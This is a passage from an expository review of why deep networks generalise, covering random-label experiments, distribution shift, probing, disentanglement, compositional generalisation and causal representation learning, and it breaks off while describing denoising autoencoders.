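# Why learned representations generalise: robustness to noise and invariance to nuisance factors

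## The puzzle of generalisation and what a representation is

Generalisation is a model's ability to make correct predictions on examples outside the set it was trained on. Deep neural networks generalise well on many tasks, even though most are large enough to memorise their training examples. Researchers still dispute why training so often produces networks that generalise rather than ones that only memorise. According to one family of explanations, networks generalise because their internal representations resist noise and discard information in the input that is irrelevant to the answer.

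### A network as a feature map and a readout

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each belonging to one of ten classes. An image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it can be stored as a list of 3,072 numbers. A small classifier for these images, such as the one in *Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026), passes the list through three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and then through a hidden layer of 1,024 units. The activations of that hidden layer are the image's representation. The final step multiplies them by a table of weights and adds a constant for each class, which gives ten scores. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

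The network computes f(x) = Wφ(x) + b, where the feature map φ turns the pixels into hidden-layer activations and the readout, W and b, turns those activations into class scores. The readout is very simple. Each class has one list of 1,024 weights, and its score measures how far the representation points in the direction of those weights. No readout can tell a cat from a dog if φ sends both to the same vector, but almost any method can separate them if φ puts the cats on one side of a plane and the dogs on the other. One can also treat the activations at an earlier layer as the representation.

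In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) judge a representation partly by how useful it is as input to a predictor. This criterion does not specify which predictions the representation should support, or on which data.

### Training error, test error and the gap

Training error is the fraction of training examples that the model gets wrong. The quantity of real interest is the error on a fresh example drawn from the same distribution, which researchers estimate with a test set that they keep out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference:

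gap = error on new data from the training distribution − error on the training data

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) give a typical case in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a reduced version of Inception, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The network has 1,649,402 parameters (adjustable weights), about 33 for every training image. It correctly classified all the training images and 85.75% of the test images, a gap of 14.25 percentage points.

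Classical learning theory links the generalisation gap to capacity, the richness of the set of functions that training can choose from. A rich enough set contains some function that fits the training examples by accident and is useless on new ones. On this account, a network with 33 parameters per image should generalise poorly unless something constrains it.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang and colleagues then replaced every training label with one drawn at random from the ten classes, and trained the same network again with the same settings. The pictures now carried no information about their labels, so the network could fit the data only by memorising it. It still reached 100% training accuracy, but scored 9.78% on the test set, which is chance level for ten classes. The gap between training and test accuracy was about 90 points. The network also fitted images of random pixels. On ImageNet,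 which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and scored 0.11% on the test set.

The two CIFAR-10 runs use the same architecture, parameter count, optimiser and images, and both reach zero training error, but their generalisation gaps are 14 and 90 points. The difference cannot come from parameter count, training error or any measure of what the architecture can fit, because these are the same in both runs.

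The argument applies most strongly to Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity. It is how well the best function in the family can match random labels of +1 or −1 on the training inputs, averaged over many draws of the labels. If the value is near 0, the family cannot fit noise, and the theory guarantees a small generalisation gap. The guarantee is empty when the value is near 1, because the family can then fit any labels. The random-label experiment measures this quantity almost directly and gives a value close to 1.

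Zhang and colleagues also proved that this ability is cheap. A network with a single hidden layer and 2n + d weights can match any targets whatever on n examples of d numbers each, which for CIFAR-10 comes to about 103,000 weights. The construction is short:

1. Choose a direction (d weights) along which the n examples all land at different points.
2. Give each example its own hidden unit, with a threshold (n weights) just before that example's point, so that each step along the line switches on one more unit.
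3. Choose the n output weights in order. Each new unit leaves the earlier examples untouched, so its weight is free to hit its own example's target exactly.

Limited capacity does not explain generalisation even when a network is trained with regularisation, which discourages it from fitting the training data too closely. With random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, the small Inception network reached 89.05% on the test set, against 85.75% without them. This gain of 3.3 percentage points is useful, but small compared with how far the network was already above chance. Networks of similar size can also generalise very differently. A plain fully connected network with 1,735,178 parameters, slightly more than Inception has, also fitted the true training labels perfectly, but classified only 52.39% of the test images correctly.

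Attri and Guth repeated the test in 2026 and also examined how memorising networks behave on unseen images. They trained 20 copies of their classifier from different random starting weights. With true labels, the copies made similar predictions on unseen images. With random labels, all 20 learned the same arbitrary answers on the training set, but on unseen images they grew more confident while disagreeing more. So the data steer training towards a common solution when there is a pattern to learn, but without one, the starting weights determine the predictions on unseen images.

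Not everyone finds this mysterious. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization". His first piece of evidence is that other models behave in the same way. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical model that has nothing to do with layers, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably. His second is that some old bounds survive the random-label test, because they depend on the function that training found and ignore the size of the set it came from. The simplest of them holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

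error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

Here P(h) is the weight assigned to each possible function h before seeing the data, with more weight on simpler functions. If a compression scheme fixed in advance can store the trained network in K bits, P(h) is roughly 2 to the power −K. A network that learned a real regularity should compress much better than one that memorised 50,000 arbitrary labels.

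This seems right about which explanations remain open, but it is weaker as a numerical account of the gap. The formula guarantees a gap of at most 14 points from 50,000 images, at 95% confidence, only if the network compresses to about 2,900 bits, or some 370 bytes. More refined versions do better, but *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 58.2% as the test error that a 2022 compression bound guaranteed for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, several times the error of good networks. The bound also doesn't identify what a network has learned that makes it compressible. Wilson names representation learning among the things that do set deep networks apart.

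### Three kinds of distribution shift

So far we have assumed that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. In practice they often do not, and the distribution can shift in quite different ways.

Under **covariate shift**, images change in style, lighting or quality, while the classes and the correct label for any given image stay the same. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs with no change in the distribution of labels given an input. *DINOv3* (2025) gives an example, using a large image model of the same name that learned its representation without labels. A linear readout fitted to that representation on ImageNet scores 88.4% on ImageNet's validation photographs, 81.4% on ImageNet-V2, a later set of photographs of the same classes, and 71.3% on sketches of those classes.

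A network's accuracy can fall when the link between a spurious feature and the label changes after training. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so the background predicts the label well even though it isn't part of the bird. A standard network reached 100% training accuracy and 97.3% average test accuracy, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Accuracy on any new mixture of these groups is the average of the four group accuracies, weighted by how common each group is. As the worst group comes to dominate, accuracy therefore falls from 97.3% towards 60%,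 even though the training set contains examples of every group.

**Entirely new classes.** The old readout has no outputs for new classes, so only the representation can carry over. *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz et al., 2020) tested 31 frozen networks, most of them trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes. It drew five more sets of 1,000 classes from the larger ImageNet collection, ranked by how far their meanings were from the original classes in WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a tree of concepts. It then fitted a new linear readout for each set. Every network's accuracy fell steadily as the classes grew more distant.

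Real shifts mix these forms. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses a benchmark of medical slides with training images from three hospitals and test images from a fourth. The fourth hospital's slides look somewhat different, which is the first kind of shift. Staining quirks that happened to predict the label in the first three hospitals may also mislead a classifier in the fourth, which is the second kind.

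### Probes

Researchers study a representation separately from the network's original readout by freezing the network and fitting a new, simple classifier, called a probe, to its activations. Two types of probe are common.

A linear probe has the same form as the readout, a weight table and a constant per class. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a probe at each of many layers without letting the probes affect the network. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network trained on ImageNet, the probe's error fell almost without interruption from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

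That fall looks odd given a basic fact about information. The mutual information I(A;B) is the number of bits you learn about B by learning A. If A is a fair coin toss, I(A;B) is one bit when B is a written record of that toss and zero when B is a second, independent toss.

Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer, so it cannot hold more information about the label than that layer does. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion. Whether the picture contains a lion is at most one bit of information, and that bit is already in the image file, though a person could not quickly work it out from the raw code. The information becomes easier to read with depth. A probe measures how easy it is to read, so a poor score does not prove that the information is missing.

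A nearest-neighbour probe does without fitted weights. The version that *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) describes works in four steps:

1. Compute the frozen representation of every training image and of the test image.
2. Find the k training images whose representations point in the most similar direction, by cosine similarity.
3. Give each of them a vote proportional to exp(similarity / 0.07), so that a neighbour at similarity 0.9 counts about four times as much as one at 0.8.
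4. Add up the votes for each class and predict the class with the most.

Göring and colleagues classified CIFAR-10 images by a plain majority vote among nearest neighbours in a network's representation. Their results show how much representations can differ when the parameter count is fixed. ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million parameters, had an error of 18.0% with weights trained on ImageNet and 63.3% with random weights. Chance error is 90%, so even the untrained network preserves some usable structure from the pixels, and a probe's score means little without the untrained network's score for comparison.

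The score also depends on where in the network the probe is placed. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, fitted more than 144,000 linear probes to current vision and language models. Probes are usually placed on the final layer's output, but this was often not the best location. When they fitted probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones, the best location moved to earlier layers as the corruption grew. Alain and Bengio found that scores improved steadily with depth in networks probed on the task they were trained for, but this pattern does not carry over to general-purpose models.

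Probes can also show which part of a network is failing. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained networks on data with partly shuffled labels. The networks fitted the wrong labels and did badly on the test set, but a probe that used the same corrupted labels to find one direction per class in the representations often classified test images much better. Writing those directions into the readout improved most of the networks without further training, though ResNet-18 was the main exception. In the networks that improved, the representation had kept much of the information needed to classify test images, but the readout was failing to use it.

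### Accompanying, causing and surviving a shift

Suppose that networks with some property, such as tight clusters of same-class images, tend to have high test accuracy. This raises three questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

To find out whether the property accompanies generalisation, it is enough to measure the property and the accuracy of many networks and see whether they rise and fall together.

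Testing whether class structure in the representations causes generalisation takes an intervention, because both could follow from some third thing, such as training that went well. Göring and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes the representations of same-class images apart but leaves the network free to fit its labels. On photographs of house numbers, training accuracy stayed near 100% while test accuracy fell towards chance, with each of the four activation functions they tried. This is good evidence that destroying the class structure destroys generalisation in small fully connected networks. It is weaker evidence that ordinary networks differ in accuracy because they differ in class structure, since the penalty is far more disruptive than anything in normal training. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep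 Neural Networks*, used a training penalty to reduce memorisation. Generalisation improved in some settings and got worse in others, which is evidence against the plausible idea that less memorisation always means better generalisation.

A property that accompanies or even produces high accuracy on the training distribution can be useless on other distributions. Sariyildiz and colleagues tested networks trained with MixUp and CutMix, which blend training images and their labels. These networks clearly outperformed the standard one on the 1,000 training classes, but the advantage did not carry over to new classes.

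## The argument that good representations explain generalisation

In a 2012 review, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and his collaborators made the fullest early case that deep networks generalise because of their representations. They assume that a modest number of underlying causes, called factors of variation, produce the data. In a photograph, these include the shapes of the objects, the materials of their surfaces and the light sources. A network that recovers these factors should cope with new inputs that look quite unlike its training examples, because the same factors produce those inputs too.

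The argument combines claims about smoothness, how many things different representations can express, whether factors carry over between inputs and tasks, and depth. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

### Why smoothness is not enough

Almost every learning method assumes smoothness, meaning that inputs close together usually have similar outputs. Some methods assume little else. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, needs training examples near every place where the correct label changes.

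Bengio and colleagues object that the number of such places can grow exponentially with the number of factors that interact. Suppose 20 yes-or-no factors, such as whether the light comes from the left and whether the object faces the camera, determine a picture, and the label depends on how all 20 combine. There are then 2^20 combinations, just over a million. A method that generalises only to close neighbours may need an example of each, and ten more factors would multiply that number by about a thousand.

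A change of light alters nearly every pixel, so two photographs of one cat can be further apart in pixel space than photographs of a cat and a dog in the same light. The smoothness assumption, that nearby points tend to have similar labels, is much more useful in a good representation than on raw inputs, and Bengio and colleagues expect simple, smooth predictors to work well there. Göring and colleagues' results support this, since the same nearest-neighbour voting rule made far fewer errors in a trained network's representation than in an untrained one's.

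### Counting regions

A very simple way to represent an image is by the number of the cluster it belongs to. Each cluster has a centre, which for CIFAR-10 images is a list of 3,072 numbers, and each image is assigned to the nearest centre. This code is one-hot, meaning that exactly one cluster is active for any image. Each extra region of the input space needs another centre. Decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods and several other classical learners also need parameters or examples in proportion to the number of regions they distinguish.

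A distributed representation describes each input with several features that can switch on and off independently. A basic feature switches on if a weighted sum of the pixels passes a threshold. It has 3,073 parameters and divides the input space in two with a flat boundary. Two such features distinguish up to four regions, and k features up to 2^k.

With 20 features, the representation has 61,460 parameters and can distinguish up to 1,048,576 regions. Clustering with about the same number of parameters has 20 centres and therefore 20 regions. It would need about 3.2 billion parameters to distinguish as many regions as the representation can.

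At most, k boundaries divide the input space into 2^k regions, and they reach that number only if the input has at least k dimensions. Twenty straight lines, for example, cut a sheet of paper into at most 211 pieces, far fewer than 2^20. Images have more than enough dimensions, but real photographs probably fall in only a small share of the regions.

Learned features can generalise better than clusters because they reuse parameters. A feature for "light from the left" is learned from every training image, whatever the object, and can apply to an object that never appeared in that light. A cluster centre depends only on the images in its own cluster, so clustering does not help with combinations of factors missing from the training set.

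Having fewer parameters limits the labellings a readout can produce. For two classes, a linear readout on 20 on-off features has 21 parameters. It can produce fewer than 2^400 of the 2^1,048,576 ways to give one of two labels to each of about a million regions. If the true labelling is one of those it can produce, a small number of examples should be enough to find it, but if the features don't match the factors that matter, no setting of the readout will be right. The counting argument therefore shows that a distributed representation can generalise far from its training data, provided that training finds suitable features.

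### Factors that carry over

The next claim is that what a network learns about one factor usually holds across many settings of the others. A feature that separates round objects from square ones in daylight should still work under a lamp, so the network need not relearn roundness for each kind of light.

Bengio and colleagues extend this from inputs to tasks. Each task depends on a subset of the factors, and the subsets overlap. Recognising a face and judging where a person is looking both depend on the eyes, for instance, so examples of either task help to train features useful for the other. Unlabelled data can help for a similar reason. If some of the factors that shape the images also determine the label, a network that has learned the structure of the images has already learned some of what it needs to predict the label. This condition can fail, since a label may depend on something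 that barely affects the image.

Bengio and colleagues cite two transfer-learning competitions held in 2011, both won by methods that learned representations. Those results show that the features were useful on other tasks, but not whether they corresponded to underlying factors.

### What depth adds

Depth lets a network reuse what its units compute, because each unit can feed many units in the layer above, and the number of paths from input to output can grow exponentially with the number of layers. For some families of functions, theorists have proved that a network with too few layers needs exponentially more units than a deeper one. Learning theory suggests that a deep network needs fewer examples if it expresses the same function with fewer parameters. However, the proofs do not show that naming the objects in photographs belongs to one of these families.

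Depth also allows later layers to build abstract concepts out of simpler ones, and more abstract concepts are usually less sensitive to small changes in the input. Pooling builds some of this insensitivity into convolutional networks. A pooling unit outputs the largest activation in a small window, so if an edge moves by one pixel and stays inside the window, the output does not change. Pooling at several layers produces features that tolerate larger movements.

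### Keeping information or discarding it

Although abstraction in this sense means ignoring some variation in the input, Bengio and colleagues prefer disentangling to invariance as a goal. Disentangling keeps information that invariance discards.

For pictures of shapes that vary only in size and brightness, a representation that holds size alone is invariant to brightness, and nobody can recover the brightness from it. A disentangled representation has one number for size and another for brightness. An entangled representation might hold the sum and the difference of size and brightness, which preserves all the information but mixes the two factors in both numbers.

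An invariant feature does no harm if the discarded factor is irrelevant to every task the representation will serve, but those tasks are rarely known in advance. Lighting, for example, is a nuisance factor for naming an object but the main evidence for judging the time of day. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical.

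The two ideas are compatible. *Deep Learning of Representations for Unsupervised and Transfer Learning* (Bengio, 2012) describes the aim as features that are each invariant to most variations but together preserve as much of the input's information as possible. In the example, the size feature is invariant to brightness and the brightness feature is invariant to size, but together they preserve all the information.

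Bengio (2013) adds in *Deep Learning of Representations* that a simple function, ideally a linear one, should predict each factor from a few elements of the representation. A new task would then need weights on only those few elements, and a handful of labelled examples might be enough to set them. It is less clear what counts as a factor. Bengio suggests that factors may be whatever one can control separately, which fits size and brightness well but is harder to apply to the style of a painting.

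Bengio and colleagues suggest that if a representation must shrink, it should drop the directions in which the training data vary least. This is a guess, and it could go badly wrong. For example, a small lesion changes very little in a medical scan, but the diagnosis may depend on it.

### An early test on handwritten characters

Bengio, Bastien and colleagues (2011), in *Deep Learners Benefit More from Out-of-Distribution Examples*, tested the claim that a network's intermediate features apply to many kinds of input. If they do, training examples from other distributions should help the network, and should help a deep network more than a shallow one. Bastien, Bengio and colleagues (2010) give the design and error rates in a technical report, *Deep Self-Taught Learning for Handwritten Character Recognition*.

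The task was to recognise digits, capitals and small letters, 62 classes in all, in a collection of 814,255 characters from 3,600 writers. The researchers also generated about 82 million training images. For each one, they took a character from the handwriting, scanned print, computer fonts or captchas, and then slanted, stretched, thickened or bent it. A second set of the same size also had noise, such as blur, scratches and background photographs. The shallow network had one hidden layer of up to 1,500 units. The deep one had three hidden layers of about 1,000 units each, which the researchers first trained without labels. They then tested every network on 82,587 clean handwritten characters, so only the training data contained unusual examples.

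| Training data | Deep, all 62 classes | Shallow, all 62 classes | Deep, digits only | Shallow, digits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean handwriting | 23.7% | 24.2% | 2.7% | 3.45% |
| Distorted characters | 17.1% | 23.0% | 1.4% | 3.85% |
| Distorted and noisy characters | 18.7% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 4.85% |

The figures are error rates on the clean test characters. When trained on clean data, the two networks had almost the same error rate over the 62 classes. Training on distorted examples cut the deep network's error by more than a quarter, to slightly below the paid human readers' 18.2%, while the shallow network barely improved overall and got worse on digits. Error rates were high for both the networks and the human readers largely because characters such as "1" and "l" look the same out of context.

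Training on extra classes had a similar effect. The researchers compared networks trained only on digits with networks trained on all 62 classes, testing both on digits, and did the same for capital and small letters. The extra classes reduced the deep network's error by 13% to 27%. Their effect on the shallow network's error ranged from a reduction of about 6% to an increase of about 4%.

These results are consistent with the claim about sharing, but the two networks differed in depth, size and pre-training. Bastien and colleagues suspected that both depth and pre-training contributed, and left separating their effects to later work. A larger network may also simply make better use of 82 million examples.

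After training only on clean handwriting, however, the deep network in the same data misread 65.2% of the distorted characters and the shallow network 68.8%. Depth therefore gave very little protection against distortions missing from the training data. It mainly helped the network learn from distorted examples when training included them.

### What pre-training showed

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, examined pre-training by itself. Their procedure had three steps:

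1. Train the first layer on images without labels, so that it captures the main ways in which the images vary.
2. Feed its activations to the second layer, train that layer in the same way, and continue upwards.
3. Add a readout and train the whole network on labelled images.

The comparison networks skipped the first two steps and began the third from small random weights. Labelled training used the same objective and method in both cases, so the study is an intervention on the initial representation alone.

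On MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, pre-training lowered average test error from 1.81% to 1.41% for networks with one hidden layer and from 1.77% to 1.37% for networks with two. Pre-trained networks kept improving up to four layers. Without pre-training, error rose after two layers, and networks with five layers failed to train.

Most of the benefit of pre-training depended on how the weights worked together, not merely on their range of sizes. When the researchers drew random weights with the same spread of values as the pre-trained ones, most of the benefit disappeared, with errors of 1.94% and 1.69%.

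Erhan and colleagues then asked whether pre-training helped networks to fit the training data or to generalise from it. At the same training loss, pre-trained networks had lower test loss, which suggests that pre-training acted as a form of regularisation. Results for layers of 25 to 800 units support this, since pre-training helped the large layers and hurt the small ones. They suggest that a small layer represents mostly the dominant variations in the images, which need not include the ones that identify the digit. This limits the idea that unlabelled data reveal the useful factors.

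But regularisation only partly explains why pre-training helps. When the researchers trained networks on a stream of 10 million deformed digits, pre-training still helped, whereas ordinary weight penalties no longer did. The pre-trained network also fitted that training stream better.

Erhan and colleagues proposed that successive layers disentangle the factors of variation, but they did not test this hypothesis. Bengio reported in 2013 that careful random starting weights and units that output max(0, x) had let researchers train deep networks directly on labelled data. Large labelled datasets therefore offered another route to a good representation, besides layer-by-layer pre-training.

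### Expressing a pattern and choosing it

The arguments from counting and depth are about what a network can express. The random-label experiment shows that this is not enough to explain generalisation, because a representation that can separate a vast number of regions can also memorise a label for each training image. The explanation also requires that training tends to produce features shared by many examples when such features exist.

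Arpit and colleagues concluded in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards. They compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on noise. In 100 short runs from different starting weights, some real images were consistently easy to learn and others consistently hard, whereas noise examples were all about equally hard. When they corrupted only some of the labels, accuracy on clean validation data rose early in training and then fell as the network began to fit the wrong labels. Dropout, a regularisation method that switches off random units during training, could also make noise harder to fit without harming generalisation on real data.

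The finding that networks learn simple patterns first is a good reply to the random-label experiment, because it explains how one architecture can both generalise from real labels and memorise random ones. However, it doesn't fully explain why training prefers simple patterns or what makes a pattern simple for a network. A simple pattern may also be spurious. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background is probably easier to learn than the shape of the bird, so a preference for simple patterns could produce good accuracy on the training distribution but poor accuracy on waterbirds standing on land.

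### Can unlabelled data reveal the factors?

Bengio and colleagues hoped that networks could separate the factors using vast quantities of unlabelled data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

A case with two factors contains the main idea. Suppose that the pictures show discs whose size s and brightness b vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 after rescaling. Now define

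u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

The new quantities u and v are also independent, each follows the same bell curve, and we can recover s and b from them exactly. The process that generates the pictures could therefore draw a size and a brightness and paint the disc, or it could draw u and v, work out the size and brightness, and then paint the disc. Both accounts produce exactly the same distribution of pictures, so more pictures cannot settle which is right. A representation with one number for size and one for brightness is perfectly disentangled on the first account but completely entangled on the second, because a change in u alone alters both numbers.

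The general theorem covers any two or more independent factors z that have a joint density. For any such factors, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z almost everywhere. The theorem therefore also covers cases such as uniformly distributed factors, where a rotation would change the distribution.

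People find size and brightness more natural than u and v, but that preference cannot come from the pictures. The theorem still allows methods that build in a suitable preference. Bengio and colleagues had listed several general assumptions of this kind, for example that only a few factors change between neighbouring frames of a video. The theorem shows that such assumptions are necessary, and a method can only work as well as its assumptions fit the data.

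Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models to test existing assumptions, using six methods on seven sets of simple images, with 50 random seeds per setting. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few noisy numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The variants add a penalty that encourages those numbers to be independent. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed.

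A user without labels also could not reliably tell good runs from bad ones. When the settings that scored best on one dataset were transferred to another, they matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials, not much better than chance.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentangled representations reduce the number of labelled examples a classifier needs. For each model, they divided a classifier's accuracy after 100 labelled examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is limited, because the methods so often failed to produce disentangled representations. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, also reports that different measures do not always agree on which representations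 are disentangled.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports that disentanglement methods with theoretical guarantees still work only on simple datasets, while the methods that perform well lack guarantees. Most of these methods, including the one the paper proposes, assume that the researcher already knows which factors to separate.

### New combinations of familiar factors

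If what a network learns about one factor carries over to all values of the others, a network trained on red squares and blue circles should also handle blue squares. Several groups have tested this on images whose factors are all known.

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) withheld different amounts of the training data. According to their follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), models with highly disentangled representations succeeded when training lacked a single combination of all the factors, but failed when it lacked a whole range of combinations, such as every square in the right half of the image. The failure remained when the researchers supplied perfectly disentangled factors directly instead of having the model learn a representation, so imperfect disentangling was not the only cause.

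In a broader study, *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), Schott and colleagues tested 17 learning approaches and found much the same. The models had moderate success on simple artificial images but did much worse on more realistic images and harder splits.

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020). They built a dataset of a million simulated images and more than 1,800 annotated photographs of the same physical set-up. Across many models, disentanglement was a good predictor of performance on out-of-distribution tasks.

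These findings may be compatible. Dittadi and colleagues included cases where the images were familiar to the network that computes the representation and new only to the predictor that reads it. A predictor that needs one factor should benefit if that factor has its own place in the vector. Montero and colleagues tested networks on combinations absent from all of training, and a well-arranged vector does not determine how later layers will handle such a combination. The positive result is also a correlation, and training that improves disentangling may improve other things as well.

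Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, traced the failure inside a network. The network had to draw a blurred spot at a given position. Its input was disentangled by design, with separate units encoding the horizontal coordinate x and the vertical coordinate y. The training positions formed a square ring with the middle left out, so every value of x and every value of y appeared, but many pairs did not.

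When asked for a spot in the middle, the networks typically drew several spots. They had combined remembered images, some with the right x and others with the right y, instead of combining the two coordinates. Liang and colleagues also measured, at each layer, how far a small change in x and a small change in y moved the activations in overlapping directions. Their score is

1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|)

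where g_xx and g_yy are the squared sizes of the two movements and g_xy is their overlap. It equals 1 when there is no overlap, and it fell in later layers. The network had entangled the factors again while learning to draw the training images. The cure was to make the network render each coordinate in the space of the image, either through a change in its architecture combined with regularisation or through a suitable choice of training examples. Networks with this constraint handled the missing region well and needed little data.

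The theorem about unlabelled data cannot explain all such failures, because they also occur when the network has a label for every factor. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models with such labels, including current convolutional networks and transformers. They varied how many factor values a test image shared with its nearest training image. Almost every model was perfect on familiar combinations, but none properly handled factor values that never occurred in training. On two of the simpler datasets, most models were nearly perfect when a test image could share several values with a training image, but did poorly in the hardest setting, where it might share only one.

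Models pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse here than models trained from scratch. This is some evidence against the claim that general visual features transfer, although the test images were mostly simple synthetic scenes, quite unlike those in ImageNet.

Keeping the processing of each factor separate did help. Camposampiero and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with two modified versions. One gave each factor its own complete network. The other gave each factor its own first layer and readout but shared everything in between, so that an error about colour could not alter the first layer used for shape.

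| Test images | Ordinary network | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN (abstract puzzle panels) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D (rendered cars) | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR (scenes of simple solids) | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| Extra parameters | none | 6–16% | 300–600% |

The percentages are the share of images with unseen combinations for which the network got every factor right. The gains are large and come from changing the architecture. But the best network on Cars3D still got at least one factor wrong on more than half of these images, so separation is not sufficient. The result also casts doubt on the idea that sharing features always helps. *On a Built-in Conflict between Deep Learning and Systematic Generalization* (2022) had already found that performance on new combinations fell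 as networks shared more of their layers between factors. Sharing seems to help when tasks need the same information and to hurt when it lets the network tie together factors that happened to occur together in training.

*FlowComposer* (2026) provides similar evidence from the task of recognising new pairings of an attribute and an object. Removing the module that separates the two lowered scores on all its datasets. Even with the module, a probe could predict the attribute from the object's part of the representation, or the object from the attribute's part, far more accurately than chance. Partial separation therefore helped, but on some datasets the module suppressed so much that it also removed useful cues.

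*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship between disentangling and combinatorial generalisation as unclear. The hard cases are those in which factors interact. For example, a shadow's appearance depends jointly on the object's shape and the direction of the light, so knowing each separately is not enough to predict how they combine.

### The causal version of the argument

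The factors often change together, because some cause others or occur alongside them for practical reasons, whereas Bengio and colleagues assumed that they tend to change independently. Locatello and colleagues suggested causal inference as one source of the assumptions that disentangling lacks. Three of them developed the idea with Bengio and others in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2021).

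On this view, a good representation contains the causal variables behind the data, together with the mechanisms that connect them. The joint distribution of the variables S_1 to S_n splits into one piece per variable:

P(S_1, …, S_n) = P(S_1 | causes of S_1) × … × P(S_n | causes of S_n)

Schölkopf and colleagues assume that these mechanisms are independent modules, so changing one does not change the others. They also hypothesise that a natural distribution shift usually alters only a few of them. A model with the same modular structure could then keep most of what it had learned and relearn the rest from little data.

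A simplified version of Waterbirds shows why causal direction matters. Suppose half of the birds are waterbirds, and 95% of each kind appear over the matching background. Species influences background because birds tend to live in suitable places. Now suppose the landbirds move, so that half of them appear over water. In the causal direction, from species to background, only one number changes: the chance of a water background given a landbird rises from 5% to 50%. The proportion of waterbirds and the habits of the waterbirds stay the same.

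If the same data are modelled in the other direction, every part of a model that predicts species from background changes. The share of water backgrounds rises from 50% to 72.5%, the chance that a bird over water is a waterbird falls from 95% to about 66%, and the chance that a bird over land is a waterbird rises from 5% to about 9%. A classifier that relies on the background has to relearn these probabilities, but one that relies on the bird's shape can stay as it is, because the way each species looks has not changed.

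This version of the argument is more precise about distribution shift than the original because it states which kinds of change a representation should survive. But it also requires knowing the variables and the direction of influence between them. People already knew both in the example, whereas a network that starts from pixels has to discover them. The network then faces the difficulty that Locatello and colleagues identified, because infinitely many generative models fit the same distribution of images and any of them could be the causal one. Choosing between them requires extra information, such as experiments that change one variable at a time or data from several environments where different mechanisms have shifted.

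## Robustness to noise

A network that never finds the causal variables may still predict well if small random disturbances hardly change its representation. Noise can disturb an image's pixels, the network's activations or its weights. A network can tolerate one kind of noise and not another, and the evidence linking robustness to generalisation is quite different for each kind, though discussions of robustness often fail to distinguish them.

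### Noise in the input

An autoencoder learns a representation without labels by reconstructing its own input. It computes a representation h = s(Wx + b) from an image x, then a reconstruction z = s(W′h + b′) from h, where s maps each number into the range 0 to 1. Training makes z as close to x as possible. If the representation has as many units as the image has pixels, the network can succeed by copying the image without learning anything about how images are structured.

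Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, closed this loophole by making the network repair damaged images. Each training step has three parts:

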